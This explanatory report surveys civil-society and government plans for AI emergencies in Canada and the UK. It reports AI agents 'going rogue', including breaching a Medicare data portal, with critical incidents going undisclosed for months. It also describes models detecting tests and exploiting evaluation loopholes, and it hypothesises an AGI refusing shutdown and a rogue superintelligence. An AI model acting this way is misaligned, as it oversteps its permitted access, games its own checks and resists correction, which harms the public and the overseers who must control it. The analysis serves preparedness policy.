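# Civil-society proposals for national preparedness against advanced AI risks

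## What national preparedness for advanced AI means

National preparedness for advanced AI is the work a government does before an AI emergency so that it can foresee, prevent, withstand and respond to one. Most governments already do this for floods, epidemics and power cuts. Since about 2021, several charities, think tanks and research institutes have argued that governments should prepare for AI emergencies in the same way. Some have written detailed plans that set out which office should take charge, what legal powers ministers would need, which events companies should have to report, and how officials should rehearse. Such plans now exist in Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, the United States and China.

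The risk of an AI catastrophe became a mainstream political topic in the autumn of 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic, accused the industry of "gambling with our lives" by hurrying to build superintelligence that can improve itself. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reported that senior scientists at rival companies backed the warning and a top Pentagon official rejected it. Researchers had long shared estimates of the chance of catastrophe, often 10% or 20%, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described lawmakers and investors asking about them too.

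Also in September, OpenAI published six reports on misbehavior by its own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They were the first under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). By mid-October the company had published 19 cases, including the breach of an Australian Medicare data portal. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of those four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). An emergency plan that starts with a call from the developer would have started months late.

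### Terms

*Advanced AI* means the most capable current general-purpose AI systems and the stronger ones likely to follow. A general-purpose system can write code, summarise a contract and plan an experiment, unlike one that only reads X-rays. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or outperforms people at most tasks, though writers set different thresholds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people in almost every domain. A country could have an AI emergency without either, because a model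 could help a novice make a pathogen without being good at anything else.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Experts disagree about how serious a situation must be before the term applies, and a policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such events from public information, called the concept "poorly defined to date". The broadest definition would include a chatbot that bypasses one of its own guardrails. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, with advisers from over 30 countries, uses a much narrower one. Its 2026 edition reserves the term for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this narrow definition on the grounds that catastrophic cases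 need a different kind of response from merely worrying ones. But an official who waits for an event to meet the narrow definition will have missed the chance to stop it when that was still easy, which is presumably why some researchers prefer a graduated scale of warning levels.

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to it. The threshold for what counts differs between proposals. If it is too low, the office receiving reports is overwhelmed by minor complaints, such as those about rude chatbots; if it is too high, the office never hears about near misses it could have learned from.

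Several governments also have an *AI safety or security institute*, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The British one, the AI Security Institute, provides part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. These institutes give governments their own technical expertise. Running the response to an emergency is a separate job, and much of the argument in the national plans is about who should do it.

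### The stages of emergency planning

Emergency planners usually divide their work into stages. In its 2021 review of security and foreign policy, the British government promised a strategy to "prevent, prepare for, respond to and recover from risks". Most schemes add anticipation as a first stage.

A government anticipates river floods by mapping the flood plain and installing gauges upstream. It prevents what it can by building walls and refusing permission for houses on the lowest ground. Some water will still come over the walls, so it prepares by writing down who gives the order to evacuate, stocking pumps, testing the sirens and running a drill. When the river rises, it responds largely by carrying out those arrangements under pressure. It recovers by drying out the houses, paying claims and finding out why a pump failed.

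The scheme also applies to AI, though imperfectly at each stage. Anticipation depends on testing models before release, which the latest International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found had become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers can miss a dangerous ability. Prevention rests mostly with the developers. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks, but most such measures remained voluntary. The later stages would be necessary even with good safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises readers to expect some incidents from frontier AI "even when safeguards are in place".

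Preparing for an AI emergency would mean settling whom to call at each developer, what a minister can legally order and which public services can run without AI. A response might involve isolating a network or shutting down a model. To recover, engineers would have to restore systems from trusted copies and find out what the AI had done, which may be difficult if the only full logs belong to the developer.

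The clearest difference from flood preparedness is that a flood agency reads its own gauges, while the equivalent data on AI belongs to a private company. For most countries that company is foreign, and its staff and servers are outside the reach of local courts. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the Future of Life Institute, two American non-profits, also compare AI with nuclear weapons in FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026). They say access to AI is harder to control because a small number of actors controlled nuclear technology, whereas AI works in many domains at once and spreads quickly among states, firms and private individuals.

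Governments may also have little time to respond. Software can copy itself and act at any hour, so a serious event could be over in an afternoon, before a cabinet committee had met. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a larger version of this problem by imagining that the events of the past century had happened ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision forced within a day would have been quite different and much riskier. Official procedures can add further delays. In the Covid-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules required 15 days' public notice.

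Planners also have very little evidence to work from. River engineers have decades of measurements, but the public record of serious misbehaviour by AI agents is short and comes mostly from the companies concerned. A plan for AI therefore has to work for events nobody has described yet. This favours general arrangements, such as a duty officer and a tested phone line, over a script for one scenario.

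### The dangers the plans address

Five dangers recur. One is deliberate misuse, above all for cyber attacks and biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and groups linked to states were already using AI in cyber operations. Several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making a biological weapon. The tests did not show that the models would give such help, so they are weak evidence of danger, but the possibility is a strong reason to prepare.

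Loss of control is the most disputed of the five. According to Computer Weekly's summary, the International AI Safety Report concluded in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet cause such a scenario, and that there was too little evidence to tell when they might. OpenAI's published cases do not overturn that judgement, but an agent whose critical misconduct goes undiscovered or undisclosed for months is at least a small-scale version of the problem.

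A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Theft is dangerous because anyone who copies the file can run the model on their own machines, remove its safeguards and avoid the developer's monitoring, and nobody can recall the copy. Plans that address theft therefore focus almost entirely on measures taken before it happens.

Planners worry about economic disruption when it is sudden, such as job losses that arrive faster than benefit offices can process claims. The last danger, loss of access to foreign AI, differs from the others because the harm comes from AI's absence. A hospital system or tax office that depends on an American model would be in trouble if the supplier failed, withdrew or obeyed a US government order to cut off service. In some countries more than half the population already uses AI. The International AI Safety Report has chapters on misuse, loss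 of control and the labour market but none on theft or loss of access. Those two are dangers from the point of view of a particular state, and they matter most to middle-sized countries that buy their AI abroad.

### Who writes the plans and how they reach government

Most of the proposals come from what this field calls *civil society*, meaning organisations outside government and business. They range from charities with a handful of staff to century-old policy institutes. Most live on grants from foundations and private donors, though a few do much of their work under government contract. Some have other ties to the state. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), for example, does independent research on security policy but belongs to the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, whose defence and security programme has paid for some of its work. Civil-society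 groups also help shape the evidence that governments share. Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Australia's Good Ancestors Policy and the American research organisation RAND were among the civil-society reviewers of the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

A proposal can reach ministers in several ways. Anyone can send written answers to the questions a department publishes in a consultation. Legislative committees invite witnesses. For example, Turner Lee (2025), a scholar at the Brookings Institution in Washington, testified on the future of AI before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in September 2025. A group can also draft an amendment to a bill and look for a legislator to propose it. Much of the remaining contact happens in private briefings, where groups take officials through a short document. Governments don't have to act on proposals made in any of these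 ways, or reply to them.

### The British forerunners, 2021 and 2023

In *Future Proof*, an early report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021) asked the British government to prepare for extreme risks while the memory of Covid-19 was fresh. They timed the report for a government spending review and included costs. Better foresight about AI research would cost £600,000 a year, a scheme to bring technical experts into government £1.5 million, and a standing team to test the government's plans with frequent scenario exercises £800,000. They compared these sums with the cost of the pandemic, which was more than £300 billion in 2020 alone.

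The report covered two risks in detail, AI and biological risk. Its five headline recommendations on AI concerned foresight, expertise, security testing of AI systems, the definition of autonomous weapons, and keeping AI out of the command of nuclear forces. All five deal with anticipation and prevention. The report did not discuss what a minister should do during an AI emergency, and it placed measures that might have helped, such as a government chief risk officer, under general risk management.

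Two years later, with ChatGPT in wide use and Britain about to host the first global summit on AI safety, the same think tank joined CETaS to write a briefing on AI alone. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani et al., 2023) judged the UK "inadequately resilient" and traced how risks arise when developers design and train a system, when people first use it, and as it spreads through society. It called on the government to collect and share analyses of AI incidents systematically, name critical infrastructure where autonomous agents should never operate, and explore licensing, registration and liability for developers. Later national plans include several of these ideas in more legally binding form. The briefing still largely omitted emergency response. It also warned that while experts disagree over which risks matter most, policy stalls and the loudest voices, often from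 industry, set the agenda.

### The case for preparing early, and the doubts

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the fullest general argument for preparing now. They estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. Once the two are comparable, they argue, scientific progress should speed up sharply, perhaps fitting a century of technology into less than a decade. During this "intelligence explosion", as they call it, lawmaking, treaty negotiations and election cycles would keep roughly their current pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some of the resulting problems could be left to superintelligent AI, provided it were on humanity's side, but others would arrive before it did, and new institutions take years to build. They suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger that marks the start of the explosion, for example the point at which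 AI does half the labour of machine-learning researchers.

They treat preparation as insurance, because much of it costs little if the explosion never comes and is worth a great deal if it does. Like home insurance, it has to be in place before the emergency begins. Bengio and colleagues describe the same "evidence dilemma" but give more weight to the risk of acting too early. A government that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed, but one that acts too early may lock in measures that do not work. The insurance argument seems strongest for inexpensive measures, such as an exercise that takes officials a few days. It seems weaker for a legal power to switch off a data centre, which affects investment and civil liberties even if the emergency never comes.

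How much to prepare depends partly on timing, and forecasts differ widely. AIGS, a Canadian group, works from a forecast of one to three years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an intelligence explosion better-than-even odds this century and says it may well begin within a decade. The FAS briefing book describes rival camps, including one that looks to the next couple of decades and another that expects cyber attacks beyond human control in the near future. The International AI Safety Report treats a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible through 2030. If the longer forecasts are right, powers written today for superintelligence may be obsolete before anyone needs them. The case for preparing for cyber attacks, stolen models or the loss of a supplier hardly changes, because these could all happen before AGI.

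Other sceptics doubt the size of the threat, regardless of when it might arrive. In September 2026 Brookings asked scholars from across the institution *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* In a separate discussion that month, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), its experts discussed the concern that existential fears were overshadowing immediate threats. A Brookings commentary of July 2025, *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, had taken a middle position. It supported governments' turn away from existential risk at that year's Paris summit, because time and money were short and other harms more urgent, but said policymakers should understand the larger threat as AI approached general intelligence. On that view, a national plan should first prove useful in ordinary emergencies.

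## Canada: the AIGS plan for an AI crisis and the federal strategy

The Canadian plan comes from AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS), a non-profit that has sent proposals to the federal government since 2022. Its founder wrote the latest one, *Preparing for the AI Crisis* (Tessari L’Allié, 2025), which proposed four actions for federal leaders to take by the third quarter of 2026. That deadline has now passed. In June 2026 the government published its own AI strategy, which has billions of dollars in funding and mostly aims to get Canadians to use more AI.

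### The forecast and the five crises

Tessari L'Allié thinks that companies could build AGI within one to three years. He takes this range from the companies, several of which call AGI their goal, and grants that they could be wrong. Whether they are right depends on two unknowns, namely how many technical breakthroughs are still missing and whether progress continues at its current exponential pace. His chart puts AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2029, each with a question mark, and mass robotics in about 2040. In the press release for the paper, AIGS Canada (2025) warned that the government might have less than 18 months to act, a period that ends in April 2027 if counted from October 2025.

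Other forecasters think AGI could take decades, but Tessari L'Allié argues that the mere possibility of a short timeline is reason enough to start preparing, because nobody gets a second chance to do so. He plans only for the years before superintelligence, after which he thinks guidance from the machines will be more useful than policy written by people. This is an odd place to stop, because it assumes that the machines will be trustworthy, and he doubts elsewhere that anyone can guarantee that.

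He expects AGI to set off five overlapping crises. The first is major accidents and attacks. An AGI system might cause harm and refuse to shut down, and neither governments nor developers could be sure of regaining control. Terrorists might also use such a system. The second is conflict between states. Whoever builds AGI first could use it to block everyone else, so rivals would feel pressure to strike before that happened.

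Each of the remaining three crises leads to the next. First, machines take over paid work. The resulting unemployment then cuts income tax receipts just as more people claim assistance, and some households default on their mortgages. Finally, people protest because they see that their jobs are not coming back or because a serious accident has frightened them, and the government may have to protect AI developers from them. Tessari L’Allié points to signs of all five crises that were visible by 2025, such as cyber attacks, export bans on chips, disruption in software and customer care, and polls showing distrust of AI.

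The chain from job losses to falling tax revenue to protest is probably the most useful part of the paper for a Canadian official. It would reach Canada wherever the AI came from, and it doesn't require any machine to escape human control. It is also the least detailed part. Tessari L'Allié calls his dates best estimates and doesn't estimate how many jobs might go, how much revenue the treasury might lose or over how many months, so the finance department could not use the paper to decide how large a reserve to set aside.

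### Why AIGS puts a global deal first

Tessari L'Allié concludes that "Canada's only option is a global solution". He argues that a country that stops AI development by itself is at the mercy of those that continue, and that economic sanctions alone are unlikely to stop a rogue developer. A worldwide pause would need more cooperation, verification and enforcement than governments have ever achieved.

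He then goes through the main alternatives to a pause. Governments could regulate frontier developers on their own soil, or buy shares and board seats in foreign ones. They could pool their money in one international laboratory, a "CERN for AGI" modelled on the European physics centre, which would hire the best researchers and lead the field. They could give every country the latest models at the same time, so that nobody gains a decisive lead. Or the first laboratory to build AGI safely could use it to police all other AI, an idea known as a pivotal act. He says every responsible path requires a global deal, whether a statement of shared principles or an enforced treaty. Only national governments have the legal and military means to carry one out.

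The pivotal act is hard to reconcile with this claim, because a laboratory whose AGI polices the world has little need for a treaty. The argument also doesn't fully support the slogan. It gives good grounds for thinking that Canada can't protect itself alone, but it doesn't show that a deal is available. If Washington and Beijing refuse to talk, Canada will have to rely on whatever resilience it has built at home. Tessari L'Allié answers that every government faces the prospect of mass unemployment and could lose control of its own AGI, so the crisis may make possible agreements that diplomats had assumed were impossible.

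He thinks Canada should lead because it is stable and well educated, has strong AI researchers and a good reputation, and is unlikely to build AGI first. He calls it an ideal neutral broker. He also counts on Prime Minister Mark Carney's experience of the financial crisis and Covid-19. Canada's neutrality is open to doubt because it is a G7 member and a close intelligence partner of the United States, which Chinese negotiators would probably take into account.

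### The four actions

AIGS wants a permanent task force on AGI, chaired by the prime minister and including key ministers, opposition leaders and provincial premiers. The government would also reconsider the priority of any project that AGI was likely to disrupt. AIGS compares this to the response to Covid-19 in 2020, when leaders put other business aside.

Canada would start global talks on AGI and host a summit by early 2026. The agenda would include whether to attempt a global pause or a "CERN for AGI", and how to prevent a winner-take-all outcome. Canada would also fund research on how to govern the technology.

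The plan for resilience at home has four parts. The economic part is to build computing capacity under Canadian control, diversify supply chains and use existing AI. The fiscal part is to prepare for lower income tax receipts and higher demand for assistance, and Tessari L’Allié suggests exploring a universal basic income. For security, the government would strengthen critical infrastructure and defence, including against drones, and prepare its security agencies for AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. The societal part is to require labels on AI output and ban capabilities that the public finds unacceptable.

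The last action is a nationwide public consultation on the core decisions about AGI, including whether to pursue it at all. Tessari L’Allié wants the results to shape both domestic and foreign policy.

In an emergency, the task force would matter most. Provinces run Canada's hospitals and much of its electricity supply, so a group in which premiers and federal ministers already know each other could save days. But Tessari L'Allié does not say who would convene it, what would trigger a meeting, or what its members could legally order. He proposes no incident reports or exercises. The plan contains very little about the hours after something goes wrong, which is where the British proposals begin.

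### Did the government adopt the earlier advice?

AIGS Canada says on its website's *Our Work* page that the government adopted the top recommendation from both its 2023 and 2024 white papers, a claim that is roughly half right.

The top recommendation in AIGS Canada's 2023 paper *Governing AI* was a central AI agency, in the form of an expert team inside the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet. The team would follow AI developments, brief leaders, talk to the provinces and coordinate federal action. In July 2024 the Prime Minister of Canada (2024) announced that a senior official, Mark Schaan, would become deputy secretary to the cabinet for AI in that same office. The government had created the team where AIGS wanted it, but gave it a rather different job. In Global Government Forum's *Boosting productivity with AI* (2025), Schaan listed five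 areas of work for his new secretariat, with adoption and productivity first and leadership in AI safety and security fourth.

A year later, AIGS Canada's *Governing AI* (2024) went further and called for a Ministry of AI with its own voice in cabinet. This was partly to move AI out of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the industry department, which AIGS thought could not both promote AI and regulate it. In 2025, Carney appointed Evan Solomon as minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation, splitting the old innovation portfolio in two, according to BetaKit's *Mélanie Joly, Evan Solomon to run newly split Industry and Innovation portfolios*.

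However, appointing an AI minister is not the same as creating a ministry. According to ISED's official biography, *Mark Schaan*, the prime minister directed Schaan in July 2025 to act as the AI minister's direct deputy, and he is now an associate deputy minister at ISED. The minister's senior official therefore works in the department that AIGS did not want to have the job. AIGS offers no evidence that its papers caused either appointment.

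The recommendations lower on the list were less successful. In both years AIGS asked for more than C$500 million for research on AI safety and governance, and urged Parliament to improve and pass the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a 2022 bill. In 2024 it warned that there was no time to drop the act and bring it back later. The act died in January 2025 when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. According to AI Governance Tracker's *Policy*, that left a voluntary code, with 51 signatories by March 2025, as the main federal means of holding AI developers to account.

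By October 2025 AIGS had stopped asking for the act and no longer gave a figure for research. Its request for a new government body had grown from a team to a ministry to a task force under the prime minister. AIGS called for a national conversation in all three papers.

### The scenarios workshop

Some federal officials had already discussed the futures that worry AIGS. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), an Ontario think tank, held a one-day workshop on them in Ottawa for about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) is CIGI's account of the workshop.

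They built the scenarios from three uncertainties about the year 2030. AI capabilities might follow any of five paths, from a stall to an exponential rise. People might or might not be able to control the systems reliably. And the lead might belong to many developers, to two, or to one. That makes 30 combinations, from which the organisers chose five:

- **AI stall:** AI stays near its current level but becomes easier to control. The main danger is misuse.
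- **Precarious precipice:** AI is powerful and mostly obeys its users, though it falls short of AGI. People hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose their influence.
- **Hypercompetition:** two or more actors control superintelligent systems, and their rivalry could lead to war at machine speed.
- **Hyperpower:** a single actor controls superintelligence and could become a global tyrant.
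- **Rogue superintelligence:** nobody controls it, and humanity's survival is at risk.

The organisers favoured extreme cases because planners usually neglect them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it highly unlikely that people could control superintelligence if it arrived soon. They still included two scenarios in which people do control it, because some companies and policymakers are aiming for that.

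The main finding was that governments must prepare for the full range of possibilities, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of this would make it irresponsible to have no plan. They also recommend arms-control agreements between the leading AI powers, limits on automation in areas such as nuclear launch, and a worldwide ban on developing AGI until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. If the leading powers won't cooperate yet, they say, other countries should lay the foundations for agreements those powers could join later. AIGS wants Canada to play a similar role.

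The workshop's scenarios were chosen for being extreme, so they don't show officials how likely such events are. Participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which keeps remarks anonymous, and the published conclusions do not necessarily reflect every participant's views. The report is therefore not evidence that the government accepts its scenarios or conclusions. It does show that the department closest to the prime minister thought superintelligence worth a full day of its security officials' time, seven months before AIGS published its plan and more than a year before the federal strategy appeared.

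### The consultation and "AI for All"

The government wrote its strategy after a month of public consultation in October 2025. AIGS released its white paper ten days before the consultation closed. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports more than 11,300 respondents, the most in the department's history, and 32 reports from an expert task force. The AI Governance Tracker lists 28 reports, but it may have counted one for each of the 28 task force members. The tracker also lists nearly 300 other submissions from businesses, public bodies and other organisations. Respondents wanted safety-focused research, risk-based regulation, infrastructure under Canadian control, AI literacy, and strong security frameworks and liability laws.

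The government published the resulting strategy, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), subtitled "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. Its central claim is that Canada will benefit from AI by adopting it. Only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and the government wants 60% by 2034. Safety is the first of the strategy's six pillars, largely because people won't use AI they don't trust. The strategy never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and it uses the word "emergency" only in passages about hospitals.

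**Leadership.** The strategy has no task force on AGI, under the prime minister or anyone else. Responsibility stays with the AI minister, and the expert task force's role was to advise on the strategy. Carney named an advisory council in October 2026. Such a council can give the prime minister outside expertise, but AIGS had asked for a standing body of officeholders who can commit their governments.

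Canada's international plans are mainly about reducing its dependence on the dominant AI suppliers. In February 2026 it launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany to share AI models and infrastructure, carry out joint research and agree on standards for evaluating AI. The government wants more countries to join. It is also working with Britain on AI safety and with Australia's AI Safety Institute on testing. These contacts would be useful in an emergency, but cooperating with like-minded democracies is different from brokering a deal between the United States and China. The strategy doesn't include an AGI summit, and it was published after the date AIGS had set for one.

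**Resilience.** The federal strategy overlaps most with the AIGS plan on computing. The Government of Canada promised a public supercomputer and large data centres under Canadian control. Partnerships still under negotiation would supply 850 megawatts by 2030, about 15% of the 5.5 gigawatts that Canadian businesses may need by then. These partnerships could later grow to 2.3 gigawatts. The strategy's societal measures include work on watermarks for AI-generated content, and new privacy and online safety laws.

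The federal strategy has no counterpart to the fiscal part of the AIGS plan. The government expects AI adoption to create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031 and says it will track the effects on the labour market, but it does not discuss what would happen to income tax or benefits if the forecast were badly wrong. This is a serious omission, which a finance ministry could easily fix by running a few pessimistic scenarios through its existing models.

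The October public consultation was large, but it lasted 31 days and was about a national strategy. AIGS wanted a longer public conversation about whether and how the world should build AGI. The strategy instead offers free AI literacy training, which may help people take part in such a conversation if one is held.

### The Safety Institute, frontier developers and certification

The security measures in "AI for All" are the part of it closest to preparedness for advanced AI. The best known is C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which would use the money to track emerging risks, do technical research and transparently evaluate AI models.

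The government opened the institute in Montréal on 12 November 2024, according to its announcement, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute establishment as part of Budget Bill 2024* gives the institute's initial budget as C$50 million over five years, which AIGS called insufficient at the time. The new funding is also C$50 million, but the strategy does not specify over how many years. The government is giving the same amount to a programme for artists and other creators who use AI, and ten times as much, C$500 million, to regional schemes to speed up AI adoption.

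How the institute spends the money may matter more than the total. Soon after the launch, da Mota and Cass-Beggs (2024), in *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*, asked whether it would prioritize the most significant risks of next-generation AI. The strategy doesn't settle this or give the institute any role in an emergency, although its staff would be among the few people in government able to judge what a misbehaving model could do.

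The government also promises to work "proactively" with frontier developers and foreign partners to protect Canadians and critical systems from cyber and national security threats. This commitment is the closest to what AIGS and CIGI propose. A good working relationship could bring early warnings and advance access to models for testing. But the strategy doesn't list what developers should provide or legally require them to provide it, so cooperation depends on the goodwill of mostly American companies.

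The planned Canada Trusted AI Certification is meant to help people recognise trustworthy AI products. The government has not yet set out what a product must do to earn the label. Certification could help a school or a small business choose software, but it would do little about a stolen model or a hostile state, since neither would go through the certification process.

### The June 2026 cut in access

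Eight days after the strategy came out, Canada lost access to two of the most capable AI models then available. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic announced that it had received a US export control order citing national security (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI in the spotlight*). The order barred foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans.

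Mythos was the more sensitive of the two. Anthropic had offered it only to a short list of countries and organisations because of its cyber security abilities, and the Canadian government had joined that list earlier the same month. Fable, a version with safeguards for general use, had been on sale for a few days. The order gave no specific reason. Anthropic guessed that officials had learned of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and said that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases.

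The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) listed the US allies Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy among the countries affected. The US government relaxed the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable. According to Fortune (2026), the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that his government had spent the intervening two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic did cut off its Canadian users, as reported, but the decision came from the US government, and American users lost the models too.

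The episode only partly bears out the AIGS paper. Tessari L'Allié warned about "loss of access to foreign compute", meaning the chips and data centres that run AI. In June Canada lost access to the models but not to the data centres. That calls for a different remedy, because a Canadian data centre can't run Fable if an American company holds the only copies. The government had been more accurate in its own strategy, where it warned that dependence on foreign models could give others leverage over Canada, especially in sensitive government and defence work.

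The federal government's response is to support Canadian models, chiefly those of the Toronto company Cohere, and open-source AI that an organisation can run on its own machines. Both would keep working after an order from Washington. Cohere's co-founder, Aidan Gomez, called the US decision a "massive wake-up call", though his company stands to gain if governments agree. Rieger found Canadian commentators concluding that middle powers need guaranteed access to foreign frontier models and that relying on American technology is risky. Washington would have to give that guarantee, so seeking it would still leave Canada relying on the US. A sensible government would probably pursue both guaranteed access and alternatives to American technology.

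This emergency was relatively mild, because few services could have come to depend on a model that was days old, and access returned in under three weeks. Neither the AIGS paper nor the federal strategy has a procedure for a longer loss of access to models that public services have used for years.

### Objections and replies

In August 2026, the Network for Strategic Analysis, a Canadian security-policy network, considered the obvious objection to the AIGS plan, which is that Canada will not build AGI and so has little reason to organise its government around it. The Network discussed four kinds of risk, including unstable arms races and AI-enabled biological weapons, and argued that all except loss of control could become real before AI surpasses human intelligence. All four could harm a country that has no AGI project. AIGS goes further, arguing that having no such project is an advantage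 because it makes Canada a more credible broker.

The Network's argument also counts against the federal strategy, which has gaps on dangers that do not depend on AGI. For example, the government mentions monitoring and reporting AI incidents as a way to build trust, but none of its listed actions sets up a reporting system. It also calls Canadian foundation models strategic assets but proposes no specific measure to prevent their theft. According to the Network, more than thirty MPs and senators from different parties have called superintelligence a national security priority.

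The government could fairly reply that a published strategy shouldn't contain detailed security plans, and it has promised to keep the document under review. AIGS is in a weak position to press some of these points because its own paper includes no reporting system or emergency procedure either.

Other critics think the future already gets too much attention. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, objects in its citizen's guide to AI that society is accepting "real present harms in exchange for speculative future benefits". It is concerned about indiscriminate adoption, existing inequalities, and what AI systems do to Indigenous knowledge and control over data. In a report for the government's task force, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy described chatbots that reinforce distorted thinking and systems that produce intimate images without consent.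 It cited polls in which only 32% of Canadians believed the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, and 89% worried about their privacy.

The Policy Alternatives argument is about promised benefits, so it applies more strongly to "AI for All", which forecasts jobs and growth, than to AIGS. But it can be extended to speculative dangers. Ministers have limited time, and a prime minister who chairs a task force on AGI has less of it for one on chatbots and children. If AGI is decades away, the people whom AI is harming now will have suffered because the government put AGI first.

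Tessari L'Allié replies that the present harms are early symptoms of the larger crisis, and that the same government has to deal with both. This argument works for measures such as labels on AI content, privacy protections and better cyber defences, which would help this year and would still help if AGI arrived in 2027. It works less well for a global summit on whether to pause AGI, which would do nothing for a teenager with a harmful chatbot. The case for the summit has to rest on the size of the danger and the low cost of holding one.

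## United Kingdom: a framework for AI emergencies from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) published *Preparing for AI Security Incidents* in the last week of September 2025, to coincide with the governing Labour Party's annual conference. The plan starts in the hours after something has gone wrong, roughly where the Canadian plan stops. CLTR's 2021 and 2023 reports had dealt almost entirely with foresight and prevention. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who runs the think tank's AI policy work, wrote the paper. TIME reported that it makes 34 proposals, which CLTR hoped the government would include in its long-delayed AI bill.

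In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, Gevao quotes the report's central complaint that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and that the present safeguards, which rely heavily on voluntary commitments by AI companies, are "imperfect and fragile". Few people would dispute the criticism of the safeguards, but the claim about powers needs checking against the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which already gives ministers broad powers.

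### A model taken from biological security

Shaffer Shane modelled his framework on Britain's approach to biological security. The government's 2023 Biological Security Strategy covers natural epidemics, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks in one plan, and divides the work into four parts: understand, prevent, detect and respond. A single plan suits AI because officials may have to respond to an emergency before they know its cause. Doctors may have to treat patients for days before they know whether an outbreak is natural or an attack. Officials facing a fast-moving cyber attack may likewise not know whether a criminal is directing an AI agent or the agent is acting on its own.

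CLTR's four objectives are anticipation, prevention, preparation and response. For anticipation, the government would secure access to information about threats from frontier AI, so that officials could assess the risks and plan for scenarios. For prevention, the government and companies would manage known threats in proportion to the danger. Preparation means regularly testing and improving the whole of society's readiness, with leading AI companies taking part. For response, ministers would have strong legal powers to make AI companies act fast during an acute incident.

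CLTR's framework has no separate heading for detection, probably because the state can't do it alone. Doctors in England must by law report certain infections, and public laboratories analyse the samples. The government has no comparable view of how millions of people are using a foreign company's model, so CLTR has to begin by asking for that information.

The legal starting point also differs. When the government wrote its biological strategy, it already had the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which lets magistrates order an infectious person into isolation and which ministers used in 2020 to close much of the country. The UK has no AI-specific legislation, according to the House of Lords Library. Official guidance tells regulators that it is vital to be able to intervene in an AI system's operations, however autonomous the system is, but doesn't give anyone the power to do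 so. Shaffer Shane therefore had to propose the powers as well as the strategy.

### What CLTR wants

The proposals centre on emergency powers that rise in severity. Ministers could require an AI company to hand over information, then direct what it does and, if necessary, restrict access to its model during the crisis.

An information order might require the company to disclose which customer was using the model, what the customer had told it to do and who else had made similar requests. A direction might require the company to suspend an account, keep its logs or make an engineer available by phone. Most companies would probably do these things voluntarily. Restricting a model is a much bigger step because it affects every legitimate user, quite possibly including the organisation under attack.

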